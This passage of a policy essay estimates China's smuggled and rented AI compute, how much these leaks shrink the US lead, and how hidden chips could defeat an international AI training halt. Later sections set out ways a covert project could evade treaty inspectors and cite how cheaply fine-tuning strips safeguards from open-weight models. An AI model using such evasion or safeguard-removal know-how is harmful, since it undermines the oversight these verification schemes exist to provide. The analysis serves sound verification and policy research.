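| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The total is about 14% of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, and just over half of it comes from smuggling and remote cloud access. ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within a factor of ten.

Almost half of the legally bought compute consists of H20s. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of these weak chips, which add up to only 224,000 H100e. H20s are arguably better than H100s for running finished models, so H100e understates their value for that use. Another 116,000 H100e comes from H800s, which Nvidia could sell for only one year. Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the computing power that came from Chinese chipmakers.

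Two outside figures support the count of 1.8 million H100e inside China. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if officials meant 16-bit operations, or half as many if they meant 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, while the 1.8 million is 9% of the world total. Neither outside figure covers the rented chips.

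The match with ChinaTalk's second estimate, which is based on demand, is weaker support than it looks because that estimate depends on assuming that 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 5.6 million H100e (at 10%) and 1.9 million (at 30%).

Epoch AI describes smuggled chips as roughly a third of China's compute, while in ChinaTalk's table they are a sixth. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI leaves out rented chips. Excluding them from ChinaTalk's table raises the smuggled share to 25%, and also using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e raises it to 33%. Epoch AI also seems to count fewer non-smuggled chips, about 1.1 million H100e, partly because its ownership data include Huawei but not the smaller Chinese chipmakers. The one-third figure is therefore the better estimate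 of how much of the hardware inside China is smuggled, while the one-sixth figure is better for comparing what Chinese and American developers can use.

### Licensed chips and Huawei's chips

Chinese companies could get far more compute without any leak if both governments let them. US officials approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD.

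The approvals cover at least 879,000 H100 equivalents. This figure is a minimum because AMD's MI325X is slightly faster than the H200. It exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute that smugglers brought into China in two years.

Few of the approved H200 chips have reached China. The records mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped". Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not delivered any H200s by mid-May, and quoted a source as saying that Chinese buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported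 that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August. Those roughly 20,000 chips are about 2% of the approved number. Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China.

The delay comes mainly from Beijing. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in May that the Chinese government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in the domestic industry. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that Beijing drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres in June. Beijing could reverse this policy much faster than smugglers could expand their business.

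Huawei cannot make up for the missing imports. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia ships 23 million H100e. Huawei's main limit is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make about a million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide, it would reach only about 11%.

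Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and some of these parts were bought illegally. So some of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's table also depends on smuggling.

Huawei's chips are also harder to use than their rated speed suggests. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, according to Epoch AI. It then went back to Nvidia's chips.

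### China's compute without the leaks

Taking the leaks out of ChinaTalk's count one at a time gives these totals.

| Chips available to Chinese companies | H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, domestic, smuggled and rented | 2.84 million | 14% |
| No smuggled chips | 2.39 million | 12% |
| No rented chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Neither smuggled nor rented chips | 1.36 million | 7% |

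The leaks roughly double China's compute, and renting adds more than twice as much as smuggling. With Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate, the first total becomes 3.05 million, and the leaks multiply China's compute by 2.2.

Simply subtracting the leaked compute may overstate the effect of the leaks, because companies that could not smuggle chips or rent cloud access would have looked for other sources of compute. Huawei could not have sold them many more chips without more memory. Licensed imports could have replaced much of the loss, since delivery of all 879,000 approved chips would make up for about 60% of the smuggled and rented compute.

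The totals may also understate how much leaked compute matters for training. H20s are poor at training, and DeepSeek's failure with R2 suggests that Huawei's chips can be too. If developers trained only on leaked chips and on the A100s, A800s and H800s they bought legally, they would have about 1.7 million H100e for training, 87% of it leaked. The true share is probably between that extreme and the leaked share of the totals, because Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips as well.

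China's share of the world's compute is likely to shrink whatever happens to the leaks. If Chinese companies lost all their smuggled and rented chips but received Huawei's entire 2026 output and every approved import, they would have about 3.1 million H100e. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, that would be about 6% of the total by the end of 2026, slightly less than the 7% in the last row of the table.

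### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. It measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

The shorter gaps in more recent comparisons depend heavily on the method. The blogger scaling01 estimated the lag in several ways just after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

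| Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average since 2023 | 7 |
| Epoch AI's index, looking back from Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI's index, fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI's index, looking forward to the level of Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6–11 |
| Artificial Analysis index, looking back from Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trend lines | 2.9 |

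The backward-looking gap is how long ago American developers reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will take to reach the level of the best American model, here Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. The forward figures are forecasts and therefore less certain, but they matter more for restraint because a leader that is thinking of stopping needs to know when its rival will catch up.

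The two indexes differ because they test different things. According to scaling01, Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which Chinese developers can see and train for. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, scoring below a seven-month-old American model.

The apparent size of a lead also depends on whether it is measured in months or in points. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. (The strongest open-weight models of July 2026 were Chinese.) At Epoch AI's long-run rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points. Both measures can still be right, because frontier scores rise in jumps and may have risen faster than usual in 2026.

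### Why compute does not convert neatly into months

The simplest way to convert lost compute into lost time is to assume that progress depends only on compute. A country that loses half its compute is then set back by the time its rivals' compute takes to double. Ending both smuggling and remote cloud access would divide China's compute by 2.08. The compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, and at that pace the setback would be five and a half months. The world's stock of chips grows more slowly, 2.6-fold a year, which gives nine months. By the same arithmetic, ending smuggling alone would set China back by one to two months.

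Models with known training compute show that this conversion exaggerates. The scores and estimates in the table come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

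Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. By the simple conversion, R1 should have been nearly three years behind, yet the two models came out within a month of each other with about the same score. Grok 3 may be an unfair comparison, because R1 had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reasons step by step, took about eight times as much compute as R1. By the same conversion, R1 should have been 16 months behind it, but the difference in score equals only about two months of frontier progress.

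Better methods explain much of this, and they spread quickly between companies. Chinese developers can also train on the answers of American models. Kimi K2 Thinking took about as much compute to train as R1 but scored almost 6 points higher nine and a half months later, about half of the roughly 11 points the frontier would normally gain in that time.

If compute accounts for about half of frontier progress, losing compute sets a developer back about half as many months as the simple conversion predicts. Both leaks together would then put rivals about three to five months ahead of where they would otherwise be, or about eight in the extreme case where only leaked and older Nvidia chips are useful for training. This correction is rough because it rests on only two models, from different companies, and the figures leave out the experiments that preceded each final run. A developer with fewer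 chips can also run fewer experiments, so the loss could grow over time.

The history of the lag does not settle whether leaked compute keeps rivals close. Epoch AI says that the Chinese share of the world's compute has fallen over time, yet the lag after K3 is shorter than the average since 2023. Compute share may matter less than people assume. Leaked chips, which Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude, may also have kept the lag from growing.

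Benchmarks also don't measure how much compute is available to run a model, so a Chinese model with the same score as an American one could still do less work. scaling01 points out that a country with a million modern chips can run many more copies of a model, and run them faster, than a country with older ones. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of Chinese AI companies, concludes that compute shortages are holding them back and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as all of them combined.

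The forward-looking lag is roughly 9 to 11 months, and adding three to five months would make it 11 to 16. The extra time would be useful to a leader that wanted to stop and work on safety, but it would not fundamentally change the leader's situation.

### Whether anyone would use a lead to slow down

People who want tighter chip controls for the sake of safety often argue that a developer needs a lead over its rivals to slow down without being overtaken. A developer that is ten months ahead, for example, can spend up to ten months testing and securing its models. On this view, every leaked chip reduces the time available for that work.

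Anthropic has made part of this argument its policy. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Even with such a lead, Anthropic would not necessarily pause.

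In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which hardly reduce its lead. The other two steps would delay Anthropic more and depend on what rivals do.

American developers already give up some of their lead to be cautious. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, six weeks before its release. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing could account for about a month of the gap, and suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models in July 2026 because of their cyber and weapons-related abilities. If so, a five-month lead was enough for delays of this length. Stopping for a year would require a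 much longer lead, which closing the leaks would provide only at the upper end of the estimates above.

The leading American companies' closest competitors are also American. scaling01 finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have followed almost the same path on the Artificial Analysis index, and they released GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 about a month apart. Each would have to worry about the other even if China had no AI chips. Closing the leaks would therefore do more for a government that wanted to slow the whole American industry than for a single cautious company.

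The current American government does not want to slow down. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. His administration has also been willing to sell part of the American lead, approving the 879,000 chips on terms that give the US government 25% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. A lead makes it possible to slow down, but if the government refuses to, a longer lead mostly increases its advantage over rivals.

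Some critics also argue that the controls intensify the race. A country that learns its chip supply can be cut off at any time has a strong reason to build its own industry and to distrust proposals for restraint from the country that cut it off. Beijing's refusal to let companies buy H200s fits this argument, as do the stockpiling of memory before the December 2024 controls and the plan for $295 billion of domestic data centres. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's software could improve faster because the shortage pushes Chinese developers to use it.

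These reactions show that the controls strengthen China's motive to race, but the controls have so far added little to its ability to do so. Even under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Beijing might have pursued self-sufficiency even without the controls. The damage to trust is harder to measure and could matter more, because any lasting slowdown needs Chinese cooperation.

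It is also unclear whether a weaker China would be more willing to cooperate. A government that expects to lose a race has good reason to accept limits that bind both sides. But a freeze would leave it permanently behind, so it might prefer to keep going and hope for a breakthrough. A government with a comfortable lead, meanwhile, gives up more by agreeing to stop. If the two countries were nearly level, neither could expect to win easily, and both might see more value in a deal. Leaks that narrow the gap could therefore make a negotiated slowdown more likely and a unilateral one less likely. The evidence so far does not show which effect is larger, a question that would matter most for an agreement to stop altogether.

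### The lag that people believe in

Leaders decide whether to slow down based on how far behind they think their rivals are, which can be very different from the actual lag. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models had "largely closed", citing a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. A percentage gap in scores doesn't convert to a fixed number of months. A leader who reads it as parity will conclude that the United States has no time to spare, while one who relies on the forward-looking estimates will conclude that it has most of a year.

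Whether Chinese models are forecast to catch up can depend on the index used. According to scaling01, if present trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but will never catch up on Epoch AI's. The race can also look closer than it is when American developers hold back their best models out of caution, because outsiders then compare Chinese models with weaker American ones.

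Leaks probably affect beliefs about China's lag more than the lag itself, because nobody can count the chips. An official who took seriously King's implausible upper limit of 9 million rented H100e would credit China with nearly 11 million in all, more than half of the world's compute. That official would think there was no lead to give up by slowing down. Reliable figures from the cloud companies could correct that belief even if China kept all the chips it has.

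## What hidden chips could do under an international halt

In a race, a fixed stock of leaked chips matters less every year. An international halt would reverse this. If the United States and China stopped all training of stronger models, the declared frontier would stay where it was, and a hidden project would have time to catch up. A project with 20,000 H200s would need two years to match Grok 4's training run, which is far too slow in a race but fast enough under a halt.

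Under a halt, the number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the world total. Scher and colleagues use this point to argue against monitoring only new chips. New chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power, but old ones can still train a model if inspectors don't know where they are.

### The draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list.

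The draft agreement sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before it. Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Those whose parameters are public cannot be withdrawn, so the lower limit is meant to keep people from improving them much. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps all three limits.

The proposed compute thresholds are guesses because, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues therefore set the main limit slightly below the training compute of the best models of 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

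The draft would also require each state, within 120 days, to register every cluster of more than 16 H100e, or with more memory than 16 H100s have, and move it into a monitored facility. States would list the chips' serial numbers, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so a state could not remove working chips from the register by claiming they were broken. Inspectors would track new chips from factory to data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

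The next table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast a cluster could break the main limit with their schedule for registering it.

| H100e in the cluster | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | day 1 | easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | day 1 | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | day 10 | unclear |
| 100 | 117 | day 100 | becoming difficult |
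| 16 | 731 | year 2 | difficult |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, so they are about 40% as long as the formula in the first section would give. For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls just before they could finish a forbidden run. But the schedule is looser than the treaty text, because it gives the smallest clusters two years instead of 120 days.

A state that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours of approval. But approval needs consensus on the Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would raise suspicion, and the draft lets states act on credible evidence of a violation, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware.

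### Looser limits and a slowdown that keeps moving

Other proposals would allow much larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them, four of which set limits. The strict limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's proposal, 10²⁵ in a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in both *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*. Under the last two plans, a company with a licence could lawfully repeat Grok 4's training run.

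A higher limit is easier to enforce. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days takes 325,000 H100s, which are hard to hide, while breaking MIRI's limit in the same time takes only about 325. But a higher limit also lets lawful models get closer to whatever level is dangerous, and it has to come down as algorithms improve. *Keep the Future Human* proposes an international agency with the power to lower the limit.

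The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A in July 2026. The plan would slow AI development without stopping it. The United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side could audit, and would jointly raise the limit on how capable AI models could be. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when models were about as capable as the best human experts. *Introducing Plan A*, a commentary by a contributor to the plan, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

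Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, reach a similar conclusion, that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. Under that plan, the declared projects keep gaining chips and the hidden one does not. MIRI's halt would leave no declared projects, so the same reassurance would not apply. The estimate of more than a decade might still hold, but it depends on how fast a hidden team could improve its algorithms.

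### If 1% of the world's chips stayed hidden

Suppose inspectors accounted for 99% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e. The missing 1% would be 200,000 H100e. Working as one cluster, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. They would match the computation used to train Grok 4 in 73 days and pass MIRI's limit in three and a half hours.

The assumption that only 1% of chips, or 200,000 H100e, would stay hidden may be too optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is already more than three times that, at 660,000 H100e. To get the hidden stock down to 200,000, inspectors would have to find at least 70% of the smuggled chips and every other undeclared chip. Plan A's figure of 1.5% would be 300,000 H100e at the same world total.

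The later a halt begins, the harder it will be to limit the hidden stock. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 135 million H100e at the end of 2027, and 1% of that is 1.35 million. To keep the hidden stock at 200,000 H100e, inspectors would then have to account for more than 99.8% of all chips.

### Falling compute requirements

Better algorithms and training data also reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability has historically fallen threefold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold by itself.

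The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to train, in 90 days, a model as good as Grok 4. The 2.5-fold rate is based on Moonshot's claim about how much more efficiently Kimi K3 uses training compute than K2, released a year earlier. The twofold rate is an assumption for a research ban that slows progress without stopping it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | At the start | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
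|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 163,000 | 82,000 | 41,000 | 20,000 | 5,100 |
| 2.5-fold | 163,000 | 65,000 | 26,000 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| Threefold | 163,000 | 54,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 | 670 |
| 7.2-fold in the first year, then threefold | 163,000 | 23,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 280 |

At the threefold rate, the hidden 200,000 H100e would be more than 30 times what the run would need after three years, and after ten years the run would need only three chips. Nobody knows whether the trend could continue that far, but it is why Scher and colleagues want to ban much AI research as well as large training runs. They expect the halt to last years, possibly decades, and they say ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued.

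A research ban is harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify such a ban, including a group aimed at covert projects. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations, but they concede that states might still miss a small effort to develop a different kind of AI.

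### Rented chips and smuggled chips

Rented chips would mostly stop being a leak under a halt. Their owners bought them openly and keep them in commercial data centres, many of which are too large to overlook. If the host country joined the agreement, it would register the chips, and inspectors would check what they were running no matter who rented them.

The technology for such checks isn't ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects states to be able to verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre that could check sensitive information without revealing it. Until such methods are ready, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site and switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

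Rented chips could still go missing if a host country stayed outside the agreement, or if their owners shipped them away before registration began. To guard against such shipments, the draft would send staff to the largest data centres on the first day.

Smuggled chips are a harder problem because Nvidia's records may show that a server went to a company in Southeast Asia when it is now in Shanghai. Location-reporting firmware would help little, since owners of existing chips could decline to install it. The Chinese government could probably find many smuggled chips if it wanted to, because dealers sell them openly, but the US government would have trouble checking whether China had declared them all. If the Chinese government were planning a secret project, it would therefore prefer smuggled chips to ones it had bought openly from Nvidia.

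Hidden chips would remain a problem even if smuggling stopped. Huawei's chips don't appear in American sales records either. The Chinese government would also have doubts about the United States, whose companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. One percent of that share, none of it smuggled, would be 140,000 H100 equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership records to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it isn't evidence that one exists. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought there were probably no large secret state facilities yet.

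### Finding a hidden site

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which it must remove. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such equipment looks odd on a building that may cover just 2,000 square metres, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air conditioning.

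Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images provides the closest thing to a measured detection rate. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small and nobody had tried to disguise the buildings, so the result does not give the probability of finding a covert site, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate one. They conclude that they cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

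Together with the falling compute requirements, this gives a rough idea of how long satellites would remain useful. The number of H100s needed to match Grok 4 in 90 days drops below 10,000 after about two and a half years at the threefold rate, or four years at the twofold rate. Even without better algorithms, 10,000 H100s could repeat the run in four years.

Newer chips make detection even harder because they do more computing per watt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. With chips two years newer than the H100, the same 10 megawatts could power about 26,000 H100e. Many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were probably newer than the H100.

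Electricity records could reveal a large site, but many other businesses use as much power at a steady rate. Koopmanschap and Barten give the examples of smelters, paper mills and 137 American cryptocurrency mines. A government could also power a site without using the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce electricity on that scale. The site would still have to release its heat, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that were underwater or otherwise hidden and protected by strong secrecy.

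A project could also divide its chips among many ordinary-looking buildings. The 200,000 H100e in the example would fill 200 sites of 1,000 each. Each site would have 80 terabytes of memory, enough to train its own copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, and could exchange updates with the other sites. The draft treats sites as one cluster if the link between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second or if they work on the same job. But a 25-gigabit link could send a 5.6-terabyte update in half an hour, so the sites could stay within the speed limit and be treated as separate clusters unless someone noticed that they were working on the same job.

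However, every extra building is another chance to get caught. If each of the 200 sites had an independent 2% chance of discovery, inspectors would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. The 2% is only an illustration, and the chances might not be independent, because one informer or careless supplier could expose many sites together. The treaty's memory limit makes it hard to divide the chips much further. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with roughly 80 to 107 billion parameters by ordinary methods, a small fraction of K3's 2.8 trillion.

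Insiders may reveal a site that satellites miss. A hidden project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and some may fear what they are building. The draft offers them anonymous channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work, so foreign intelligence services could keep track of many of the most important ones. But the government hiding the project would find it easier to watch and vet such a small group, and could tell most other staff very little about the project's purpose.

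### From an old model to a dangerous new one

Repeating Grok 4's training run would not create a new danger, since anyone can already download a stronger model, Kimi K3. To create one, a hidden project would have to surpass the best models that existed when the halt began. The frontier training run of July 2026 took about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the earlier trend held. If the next generation needed five times as much, the 200,000 hidden H100s would take five years to train it with existing methods. If better methods cut the compute requirement to a third each year, the project could wait two years and then finish training in less than seven months.

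If the research ban worked, the hidden project would have to find most of those better methods by itself, and its experiments would need chips too. In one year, 200,000 H100s could perform about five times as many operations as Grok 4's training run. A run of that size would therefore use a fifth of the year's compute, close to the share that MiniMax spends on its final runs, and leave the rest for experiments. But MiniMax can read other companies' papers and train on their models' answers. A secret team under an effective halt would have much less to learn from, so the threefold rate, which reflects the work of researchers around the world, is probably too fast for it.

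Chip failures would offer less protection. If factories sent all new chips to monitored sites, a hidden project could not replace the ones that broke. But even if half of the remaining chips failed each year, 25,000 of the original 200,000 would be left after three years. That is slightly more than a model like Grok 4 would need at the twofold rate, and four times what it would need at the threefold rate.

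A project with fewer chips could improve an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 H100s would pass the draft's 10²³ limit on further training in little more than a day. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored would pass it in 73 days, although they have too little memory to train the largest open-weight models in the ordinary way. Moonshot invested heavily in this later stage of training for K3, so it could be a way to reach new abilities with less computing power than a huge initial run. The limit on further training may therefore be the hardest of the three to enforce.

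Hidden chips could also run existing models to do AI research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models of the time did not clearly seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much in this way. Models have improved a good deal since. If a halt began after some models could do this research well, inspectors would have to look for hidden chips that were only running models, as well as hidden training runs.

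### What the smuggling cases show about detection

Epoch AI's median estimate that investigators detected 25% of chip smuggling is a poor guide to how many chips inspectors would find under a halt, because American investigators were looking for chips in a country whose government had no duty to help them. The public allegations still add up to about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself, according to Epoch AI.

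If China wanted to comply, its police could question dealers, search warehouses and compare electricity bills with declared equipment. The draft treaty would also let governments buy chips from their owners, or move the chips to a monitored site and let the owners keep using them remotely. A company that bought 300 smuggled chips to run a chatbot would have little reason to turn down such an offer. The government would therefore probably find out about most of the chips in private hands.

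The cases show how inspections can fail. Inspectors under a halt would need to check serial numbers and confirm that the machines work, to catch tricks like the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed showed that chips were missing but not where they had gone. Under MIRI's draft, the host country would at least have to explain such a gap.

No public case shows whether inspectors could find a large cluster that a government was hiding. Smugglers have to find customers, so they advertise, issue invoices and talk to strangers, and much of what investigators know comes from these traces. A government could finish buying chips before the halt began and keep them at a military site, which would leave far fewer traces. A cluster of 200,000 H100e would need less than a third of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already delivered.

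## Dangers that need few chips: weapons, cyberattacks and self-sustaining AI agents

Someone who wants to misuse an existing AI model may be able to download it instead of training one. Three of the routes to catastrophe in the first section can start with an existing model: biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI agents that keep themselves running with nobody in charge. Export controls can't realistically make leakage small enough to block these routes. Even if investigators had stopped 99% of the smuggling in Epoch AI's median estimate, about 6,600 H100e would still have reached China, enough to run some 400 copies of Kimi K3.

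### Running, altering and training a model

K3 is one of the most demanding open-weight models to run. Its model card recommends at least 64 AI chips, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Tom's Hardware gives the same number for Nvidia's H20, a weak chip, and 64 H20s equal only about 10 H100e.

The recommendation is probably meant for companies that serve many users. The published parameters of Moonshot AI's K3 fill 1.56 terabytes, and the cloud company Lambda runs one copy on 16 GPUs. A public recipe for running K3 uses two H200 servers, which normally hold 16 chips in total. LMSYS, a group that writes software for running models, includes measurements on just eight GB300s in *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*.

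MIRI's draft treaty would cover even a cluster of sixteen H200s, but only because it limits memory as well as computing power. The cluster counts as 16 H100 equivalents, which the draft allows outside monitored facilities. But it has more than the permitted 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and K3's parameters alone take up more than that. A 120-billion-parameter model on two H100s would be within both limits.

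Altering a model takes little computation too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has a model's parameters can undo that by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new material. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that a team at the think tank tested several open-weight models and found it trivial and cheap to remove their safeguards.

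*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives an idea of how much computing power a much harder case might take. It tested models whose training data contained no texts on dangerous biology, and found that they resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material. Training K3 on that many tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at six operations per active parameter per token. Sixteen H100s could do that in about eight hours at 40% utilisation. That is about 1/500 of the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft would allow for further training of an existing model.

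This is harder than it looks from the arithmetic, because training all of K3's parameters in the ordinary way takes the memory of at least 420 H100s. Developers can avoid most of that memory requirement by training a small set of added parameters instead. LMSYS did this in a 12-hour run that raised K3's score on a mathematics contest from 43% to 77%.

Training a biological design model from scratch takes more chips. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences, and scientists use them to design new sequences. The largest version of the Arc Institute's Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. By the same rule of six operations per parameter per letter, training it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 700 H100s running for 90 days.

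| Task | H100e | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Run a 120-billion-parameter model | 2 | – |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 16 | – |
| Fine-tune Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens | 16 | 8 hours |
| Train Evo 2 from scratch | 700 | 90 days |
| Match Grok 4's training run | 163,000 | 90 days |

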